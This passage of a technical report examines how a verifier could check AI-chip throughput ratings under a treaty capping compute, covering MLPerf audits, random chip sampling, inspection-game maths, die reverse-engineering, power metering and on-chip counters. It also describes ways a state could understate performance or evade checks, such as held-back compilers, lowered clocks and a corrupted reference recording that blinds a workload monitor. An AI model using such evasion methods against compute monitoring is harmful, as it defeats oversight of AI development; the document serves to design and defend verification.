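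- TEST04 looks for remembered answers by comparing the speed on repeated queries with the speed on different ones.
- TEST05 repeats the speed run with other seeds. The older submission rules require it for several models, but a newer list in the guide to MLPerf's compliance tests leaves it out.

Submitters run these tests themselves. The load generator switches to compliance mode when it finds a file called "audit.config" in its folder, and software on the same machine could look for that file too. The guide describes the tests as a complement to independent audits.

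According to *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), an MLPerf auditor picks benchmarks at will or at random, watches the company run them again and compares the results with those submitted. By convention, MLPerf treats a difference of more than 2% as material. The auditor can also ask the company to change the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. This should make the answers worse but leave the speed about the same. If the speed changes a lot, the software may have been tuned to that exact model.

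The audits involve little surprise. Sessions take at least four hours and can be split to suit both sides. The auditor normally connects remotely. If that is impossible, the company's staff share a screen and type the commands. The auditor checks the accelerator's model, but the guidelines do not provide for selecting individual chips from a larger stock.

MLPerf's rules were written for companies that want high scores, and most would do little against a state that wants a low one.

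| MLPerf safeguard | What it prevents | Effect on a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on benchmark detection | Special treatment of the test in either direction | Makes a hidden slowdown a violation, if someone finds it |
| Seed released a week ahead | Long tuning to one sequence of queries | None |
| TEST01 | Careless answers in the speed run | None, because a slow chip can answer correctly |
| TEST04 | Remembered answers | None |
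| Released software only, for systems on sale | Scores from software that customers cannot get | None, because the older version may also be on release |
| Audit repeats the submitted test | Scores that the system cannot repeat | None, because the chip repeats its low score |
| Audit changes the model | Tuning to one exact model | Exposes a slowdown tied to that model |

Some of MLPerf's procedures would help a state that wanted a low score. Submitters choose which benchmarks to enter and can withdraw results until shortly before publication, so a state that accidentally scored 0.8 could withdraw that result. Under the 2019 rules, the score in the test of live queries was the highest rate that a system could sustain in all five runs. This prevents a lucky run from counting, but it would let a state lower its score by spoiling one run. The submission rules provide for correcting a published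 result when fixing a violation reduces performance by more than 5%, but not when the result should have been higher.

Peer review, on the other hand, might work better under a treaty. Every submitter must review at least one other submission, and all of them can see each other's code before publication. The committee that settles disputes includes representatives of competing companies, who may vote even on their own results. A company has no reason to complain that a competitor's score is too low, but a rival state would have a strong one, because underrating a chip would let the other side hold more of them. However, each state would have to show its rivals the code for its submissions, which most governments would not accept.

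### Drawing the chips at random

Suppose a state declares a large stock of identical chips, but a share f of them are really a faster type. If the verifier draws n chips at random, the probability of getting at least one of the faster ones is:

probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips differ from the declared type, 59 random draws give a 95% probability of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 59 draws work about as well for 166,667 chips as for 10,000. If only 1% of the chips differ, the verifier needs 299 draws for the same probability.

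This check takes little work compared with what a state could gain by mixing in faster chips. If 5% of its chips were twice as fast as declared, its capacity would rise by only 5%, and 59 draws would probably find at least one of them. This assumes that the verifier recognises every faster chip it draws. If it recognised them only half the time, it would need 119 draws for the same chance of detection.

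Random draws also remove the small gain a state could get by submitting its slowest chips. The verifier needs a complete list of serial numbers before the draw, and should test the selected chips immediately or seal them so that nobody can swap them.

Drawing chips at random does not help against software installed on every chip. If every chip runs a slow compiler during the test, no chip differs from the others, so the verifier will not find one that does, however many it draws.

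### How often to inspect

A verifier cannot test everything all the time, so it has to decide how many inspections are enough to make cheating a bad bet. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Let p be the probability of an inspection in a given period, d the probability that an inspection detects a state that is cheating, g what the state gains by cheating undetected, and L what it loses if caught. A cheating state can then expect:

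expected payoff = (1 − p × d) × g − p × d × L

Honesty pays zero in this model, so cheating does not pay if:

p > g / (d × (g + L))

Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 9 and an inspection detects cheating half the time. Then p must exceed 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, so the verifier has to inspect in slightly more than one period in five. With the same gain and loss, the required rate rises quickly as detection gets worse:

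| Probability that an inspection detects cheating | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 0.11 |
| 0.5 | More than 0.2 |
| 0.2 | More than 0.5 |
| 0.1 | More than 1 (impossible) |
| 0.02 | More than 5 (impossible) |

If d, the chance that an inspection detects cheating, is g / (g + L) or lower, even an inspection in every period will not deter cheating. That threshold is 0.1 here. When better software is held back, d is probably this low, because a verifier could run a random workload at an unannounced time on chips it chose and still measure only the speed of the old compiler. If d were 0.02, the loss would have to be more than 49 times the gain to deter cheating, even with an inspection in every period.

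More inspections per period would help if their chances of success were independent. Six inspections with a 2% chance each would together detect cheating about 11% of the time, just enough in this example. But when every inspection fails for the same reason, the chances are not independent, and the verifier has to raise d by other means, such as interviewing the engineers who use the better version.

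The values of the gain g and the loss L are guesses too. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive will put a very high value on extra computing. If an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting cheating and the gain is at least as large as the loss, no inspection rate will deter that government. The loss also depends on whether others believe the evidence. A state caught running at 0.8 can claim that its engineers finished a new compiler last week. If this excuse halves the expected loss to 4.5, the required inspection rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.36.

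False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest states risk being punished. If inspections wrongly condemned an honest state 5% of the time, the required rate in the first example would rise from 0.2 to about 0.22.

An agreement can also limit memory, which slow software does not change. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its limit of 16 H100-equivalents to memory as well as to computing capacity, and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. If the 26 chips rated at 0.6 that fit under the computing limit each had 80 GB, like an H100, they would have 2,080 GB in total and come under the agreement anyway.

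### Rating a chip by its highest credible reading

The verifier can also reduce what a state gains from a low score. Under one possible rule, a chip's rating is the highest throughput anyone has credibly observed, relative to an H100. The official test sets the initial rating, and any faster reading replaces it, whether it comes from a disguised test, an unannounced one or the state's own work. MLPerf has a similar rule that guards against scores that are too high. A company that submits results for a system not yet on sale must later submit equal or better ones for the finished product, or MLPerf marks the early results as invalid.

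The state keeps its advantage until the verifier gets one true reading, which ends it permanently. If the chip from the earlier example goes from 0.6 to 0.8, the state has to switch off 41,667 of its 166,667 chips. If the verifier inspects in one month out of five and half of those inspections produce a true reading, the first will come after ten months on average. With monthly inspections that succeed 2% of the time, it will take 50 months on average. The rule therefore adds little against held-back software unless the verifier also measures real jobs.

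To find the highest speed, the verifier should compare long averages, because the highest of 100 short readings with a standard deviation of 1.5% will on average be about 3.8% above the true speed.

The kind of work matters more. A chip that scores 0.5 on memory-limited work and 1.0 on arithmetic has a geometric mean of 0.71, but it would be rated at 1.0 if only its best result counted. Its owner would then be allowed 29% fewer chips than if the rating were the geometric mean. Keeping a separate record for each kind of work and averaging the records avoids this.

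The size of the system has to be fixed too. According to AIwire (2025), Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 NVL8 on a large language model. The newer system has 72 chips and the older one has eight, so its throughput per chip was up to about 3.3 times as high. That figure includes the benefit of faster connections between the chips, which a smaller system would not have.

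Records also go out of date quickly. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the best systems improved by up to 50% in six months in some tests of a language model. This compares different systems, so it overstates what software alone can do for one chip. But if the H100's score stayed fixed while every other chip's record rose, ordinary progress would raise all the ratings and tighten the cap without anyone deciding to. Rating the H100 by its highest reading too would prevent most of this.

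Someone also has to decide which readings are credible, and a rival's intelligence service may refuse to reveal the source of a high one. Accepting only readings that both sides witnessed would exclude invented figures, but also leaks, which may be the only evidence that software was held back. As a compromise, an outside figure could trigger a new test without directly changing the rating.

### Secrecy, disruption and fairness

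Governments would object most strongly to unannounced access. A data centre that trains advanced models holds those models and the code and data behind them, and its owner would want to clear all of this from the machines before letting inspectors in. That would also leave time to lower a power limit or reinstall an old driver. The rules could require operators to leave the drivers, firmware and settings alone while they clear the memory, but the verifier would need records it trusted to check that they had complied.

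Disruption is a smaller problem. If 59 randomly chosen chips are all in different eight-chip servers, testing them takes 472 chips out of use, about 0.3% of a stock of 166,667. A synchronised training job would stop if it lost one of those servers and had no spare. Stopping an entire cluster for four hours, the length of the shortest MLPerf audit, would lose 0.05% of a year's computing. The timing could matter more than the lost hours if a test interrupted military work or a run close to its deadline.

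Rating chips by their highest reading is unfair to states that optimise well. Suppose two states own the same model of chip, but only one has the engineers to raise its reading from 0.6 to 0.8. That state's chip allowance falls by a quarter. The rule can be defended because the state also gets a third more computing from each chip, and the cap is meant to limit computing.

The opposite version would give every owner of that model the highest rating anyone has achieved with it. Baker and colleagues suggest something close to this for utilisation, which they would estimate from the best results on similar workloads and clusters. A state with good engineers would then get no higher a rating than other owners, but a state with weak engineers would be rated for computing it never gets. They admit that the technical help they suggest for such states amounts to technology transfer, with political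 drawbacks that payment might reduce. A government that restricts chip exports to a rival is unlikely to teach that rival's engineers how to use its chips better.

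## Physical inspection and power measurement as cross-checks

Disguised, random and unannounced tests run on the state's machines, through the state's drivers and compilers. A verifier can also collect evidence that doesn't pass through that software, by counting the arithmetic circuits on a chip or metering the electricity it uses. Neither method gives a throughput rating, but both can help the verifier judge how much a low score might understate the chip's true throughput.

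### Ceilings on throughput

No software can make a chip do more operations per second than its circuits allow. If a chip with a peak specification of 1,000 TFLOP/s scores 600 in a test, its true speed is at most 1,000, two-thirds higher than the score. A genuine score above 1,000 would mean that the verifier had the wrong peak.

On programs that fetch a lot of data, the chip's memory sets a lower ceiling:

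ceiling = the smaller of peak and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

If a program does 100 operations on each byte it fetches, a chip that fetches 3 trillion bytes per second, roughly what an H100 can do, can't exceed 300 TFLOP/s on it. A rival chip with the same peak and half the bandwidth can't exceed 150. If the H100 reaches 240 and the rival 120, the rival's rating on this program is 0.5, and it could rise to at most 150 / 240 = 0.625. A verifier that knew only the peak would have to allow for a rating of up to 4.1. The memory ceiling can therefore clear an honest state of suspicion, provided the verifier checks that better software couldn't reduce the data the program has to fetch.

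### Finding the peak without the maker's help

Since a chip maker might help the state by publishing a false specification, Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to check a chip's peak performance. The verifier can make a rough check by comparing the chip with known ones. For a precise figure, the verifier can remove the chip's layers one by one, scan them, and work out from the circuits how many operations the chip can do, or bytes it can fetch, per clock cycle. The verifier would then have to find the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

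An antenna would show only the chip's clock speed at the time of the inspection, which operators might have lowered beforehand. To set an upper limit on the chip's throughput, the verifier needs the highest clock speed the chip can sustain. It might find that speed by raising the clock on a chip in its possession.

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes how analysts take a chip apart. They dissolve its plastic package with acid, or mill off the lid if it is metal. They often cut down through one chip first to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is. They then etch, polish or blast away the layers of a second chip and photograph each one with a scanning electron microscope. Each picture covers only a small part of a layer, so software stitches the pictures together. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that use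 these methods, puts the number of images at up to 1,000. Finally, the analysts trace the wires to reconstruct the circuit.

A verifier who only wanted the peak could probably skip most of that last step. An accelerator contains thousands of copies of the same arithmetic circuit, so identifying one and counting the rest might be enough. The sacrificial cut would also help with the rough comparison by revealing which manufacturing process produced the chip. A chip with the same area as an H100, made by a similar process, has room for a similar number of circuits.

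Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, which makes scanning slow. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100 chips, one for each layer, would cost about $3 million. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results need several samples and that the equipment costs millions of dollars. These are small sums for a treaty between major powers, and a few hundred chips would be a tiny fraction of the stock of a state with 166,667.

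Published methods have not kept up with chip manufacturing. Most papers in the survey that named a manufacturing process studied one introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four dealt with the three-dimensional transistors that arrived around 2012, and none with the design that began to replace them around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues warn that analysts cannot properly verify current chips. Intelligence agencies may be well ahead of the published work, since the survey finds that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain checks. But an inspected state would have little reason to accept a ceiling from a secret method.

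A scan can also overstate a chip's peak throughput by counting circuits that are switched off. Few large chips leave the factory without a defect, so chip makers commonly include spare circuits and switch some off. A scan detailed enough to show the arithmetic circuits could also reveal much of the rest of the design, so an honest state might refuse it to protect its secrets.

### The cost of assuming high utilisation

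Even if the verifier knows the exact peak, it doesn't know how much of that peak the state's real jobs achieve, so Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation. If the state's engineers found a way to beat the assumed figure, the change might also show up in the chips' power use.

The same assumption could replace a throughput test altogether. A state would then gain nothing by running the test slowly, because the test would no longer affect the rating. Honest states with slow chips would pay for this. Suppose a chip has the same peak as an H100 but really achieves 30% utilisation on work where the H100 achieves 50%, so its true rating is 0.6. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, its owner would get:

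| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip's rating | Chips allowed | H100-equivalents delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0.6 | 166,667 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 55,556 | 33,333 |

Assuming 90% utilisation would deprive this state of two-thirds of the computing it is entitled to. Assuming 50% for every chip, including the H100, would give the same result as a cap on peak specification. An assumed utilisation improves on peak specification only if the verifier has good evidence that one type of chip can reach a higher utilisation than another.

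The same problem arises when a verifier checks whether declared jobs explain all the hours that a state's chips ran. If an honest operator uses 1,000,000 chip-hours at 30% utilisation and the verifier assumes 50%, the declared work explains only 600,000 of them, leaving 400,000 unaccounted for even though the operator hid nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that if an operator says it runs its chips at low utilisation to give users quick replies, the verifier might confirm this by timing the replies from the user's side.

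### Energy and the number of operations

Electricity is a natural thing to measure because every operation uses some. The power a chip draws is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A chip's power overhead includes current that leaks through idle circuits. If the energy per operation were constant, a verifier could calculate the chip's speed by subtracting the overhead from the measured power and dividing the result by the energy per operation.

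The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. In the preprint *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. (Baker also led the report on verifying international agreements.) An operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Most of this variation came from the number format, since arithmetic on longer numbers switches more transistors. The energy also depends on the values being computed, how far the data has to travel, and the chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed.

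Even among 16-bit operations, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so one kilowatt-hour of computing energy could supply between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 of them. The overhead also varied, from 63 watts when the chip was cold and idle to 96 watts just after heavy work.

A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include the cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip avoids this, although Baker and colleagues note that it may require redesigning the servers and fitting thousands of sensors. They propose that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and that the owner be allowed to examine a random sample of the devices.

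### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared computing an operator could run without the meter showing it. In their set-up, an operator declares a job. The verifier has a meter that the operator can't tamper with, and knows that the declared job really ran in the declared number format. The study's central quantity, β, is:

β = most hidden work the meter can't rule out / most work the chip could do in the same period, in the declared format

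A β of 0 would mean that the declared job accounts for everything the chip did, and a β of 1 would mean that the chip could have done a full period's worth of extra work. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a shorter number format, in which the chip does more operations per second.

Hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared job leaves free, and its energy has to fit within the verifier's uncertainty about how much an honest run would have used. The smaller of these two limits determines β. The study calculated both from the measured energy costs and the chip's published peaks, and obtained a worst case of 1.16.

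The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that assumes every condition favors the operator at once, and the study doesn't show that a real chip could reach it. To test what a real chip could do, the researchers compared honest runs with runs that did extra work but used the same total energy. The extra work came to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which is a lot of computing to miss, and all of these runs would have passed the verifier's check. The true worst case for that A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

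The bound falls if the verifier knows or assumes more. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the work on its own chips, and knows the clock speed and where the data was | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work is one of two kinds of AI computation that the team measured | 0.071 |
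| The chip stayed loaded throughout, never in its cold idle state | 0.059 |

The last figure would make a power meter very useful, but its conditions are hard to meet. Nobody has a deployable way to observe a chip's clock speed without trusting its owner, and without that the bound stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs the job. The figure also assumes that a cheater would want to run only a certain kind of hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study, not a general guarantee.

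The measurements also come from one model of GPU in one cluster, and the team could not set its clock speed. An operator who could set it would probably have more room to hide work. The energy readings came from the A100's built-in counter. An external meter would also measure power supply losses and some of the cooling power, which would widen the uncertainty. The study does not extend its bound from a single device to a whole data centre.

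### From hidden work to a hidden speed

These results are about undeclared work, not ratings, so a β of 1.16 doesn't mean a rating could be wrong by 116%. In a rating test, the verifier supplies the program and already knows how many operations it contains. The verifier wants to know how many more the chip could have done, but a chip uses no energy on operations it doesn't do.

Uncertainty about the energy used per operation matters for ratings. Suppose an A100-like chip draws 200 watts above idle in the test and uses 1.5 picojoules per operation, so it performs about 133 trillion operations per second. In daily work it draws 300 watts above idle. If that work is also in 16-bit numbers and uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, the chip performs between 137 trillion and 273 trillion operations per second, which is anywhere from 3% faster than in the test to about twice as fast.

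The extra 100 watts would still be a reason to ask questions, particularly because lowering the clock speed reduces power draw. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking meter readings against the site's cooling and electrical equipment. If a state had installed enough of both for 700 watts per chip, but its chips drew 350 in the test, it would need to explain the difference. It might have planned for a later model, or memory might have limited the test. Inspections like this need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technical checks that aren't ready.

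External sensors could be used more directly, to time the state's declared jobs. If the verifier knows how many operations a job contains and a sensor shows when it started and stopped, dividing the operations by the time gives the chip's throughput in real use, without relying on the chip's software. Sensors seem to be good at recognising jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a monitor measured the current in an Nvidia H200's supply cable. Although it was trained only on permitted work, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work on the test day, typically after three seconds.

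However, the monitor depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising an alarm on the declared work. A rating test has the same weakness, because the state controls the chips while the verifier takes the measurement that all later ones rely on. The experiment also used one GPU and a small model. The monitor detects departures from declared work but does not count operations.

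Timing jobs reintroduces β. A chip that takes a long time on a declared job may be slow, or it may be fast and doing undeclared work at the same time. A power meter alone can't reliably distinguish the two. A short time is better evidence, because a chip can't finish a job faster than its real speed allows.

### Counters inside the chip

The simplest evidence of a chip's speed would be the chip's own count of the operations it carried out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and power. A verifier could use those counts to see whether a chip had run slowly throughout a test or had spent much of it waiting.

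Ansari considers reusing these counters the cheapest form of on-chip metering, but also the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers built them for debugging, and the chip's firmware gives access to them. Whoever writes the firmware, whether a state or its supplier, may be able to change the counters' readings.

Adding new monitors doesn't remove the problem. *BARE-AI* (2026) describes a design that uses built-in performance monitors to detect attacks on the numbers stored in an AI model. It acknowledges that the design gives no more protection than the underlying chip if an attacker compromises its trusted firmware, and that a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip. Those limitations are serious if the inspected state designs the chips it uses.

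Some proposed counters would be hard for a chip's owner to alter. One design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that entered or left the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for enough new chips to replace the old ones. A treaty signed before then would have to deal with chips that have only ordinary counters. Koopmanschap and Barten think external measurements might cover chips without built-in security, but leave open whether the measurements would work in every case.

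### One low score against its ceiling

Kimpson and colleagues' figures for the A100 show how a verifier might use a chip's published peak as a ceiling. The A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in FP16, and the chip reached 246.9 TFLOP/s, or 79%, when multiplying large matrices. This workload comes closest to a chip's peak, so slow memory is unlikely to explain a low score.

Suppose the verifier tests another state's chip on the same work, after a scan has confirmed that its peak is also 312. The chip scores 150, or 48% of its peak. Comparing this score with the A100's is more useful than comparing it with the peak, because even the well-supported A100 fell about a fifth short of its peak. If the new chip can match the A100, its true speed is 65% higher than its score, and the state could hold 65% more computing than its cap allows.

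The verifier then has to consider honest causes. Identical chips have differed by up to 14% on this kind of work, and Intel's later software made one of its chips up to 18% faster. Together these could bring an A100-like chip down to:

246.9 × 0.86 / 1.18 ≈ 180 TFLOP/s

A verifier could therefore reasonably start asking questions when a score falls below about 180, which is 58% of the ceiling. It could ask for the clock speed and power limit during the test, ask when the state last updated its software, and repeat the test on chips it chooses. This threshold is rough because it combines measurements from different chips. It would also miss some cheating, because a state that kept its score at exactly 180 could still have 37% more computing power than it declared.

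A score of 150 wouldn't prove that the state had cheated. Nvidia's engineers once made a system up to 2.7 times as fast through software alone, so a chip with immature software could score far below the A100 without any cheating. The A100 itself would have fallen below the line in 8-bit arithmetic. Its published peak in that format is 624 trillion operations per second, and Kimpson and colleagues, who had no reason to make the chip look slow, measured 307.7 trillion, or 49%.
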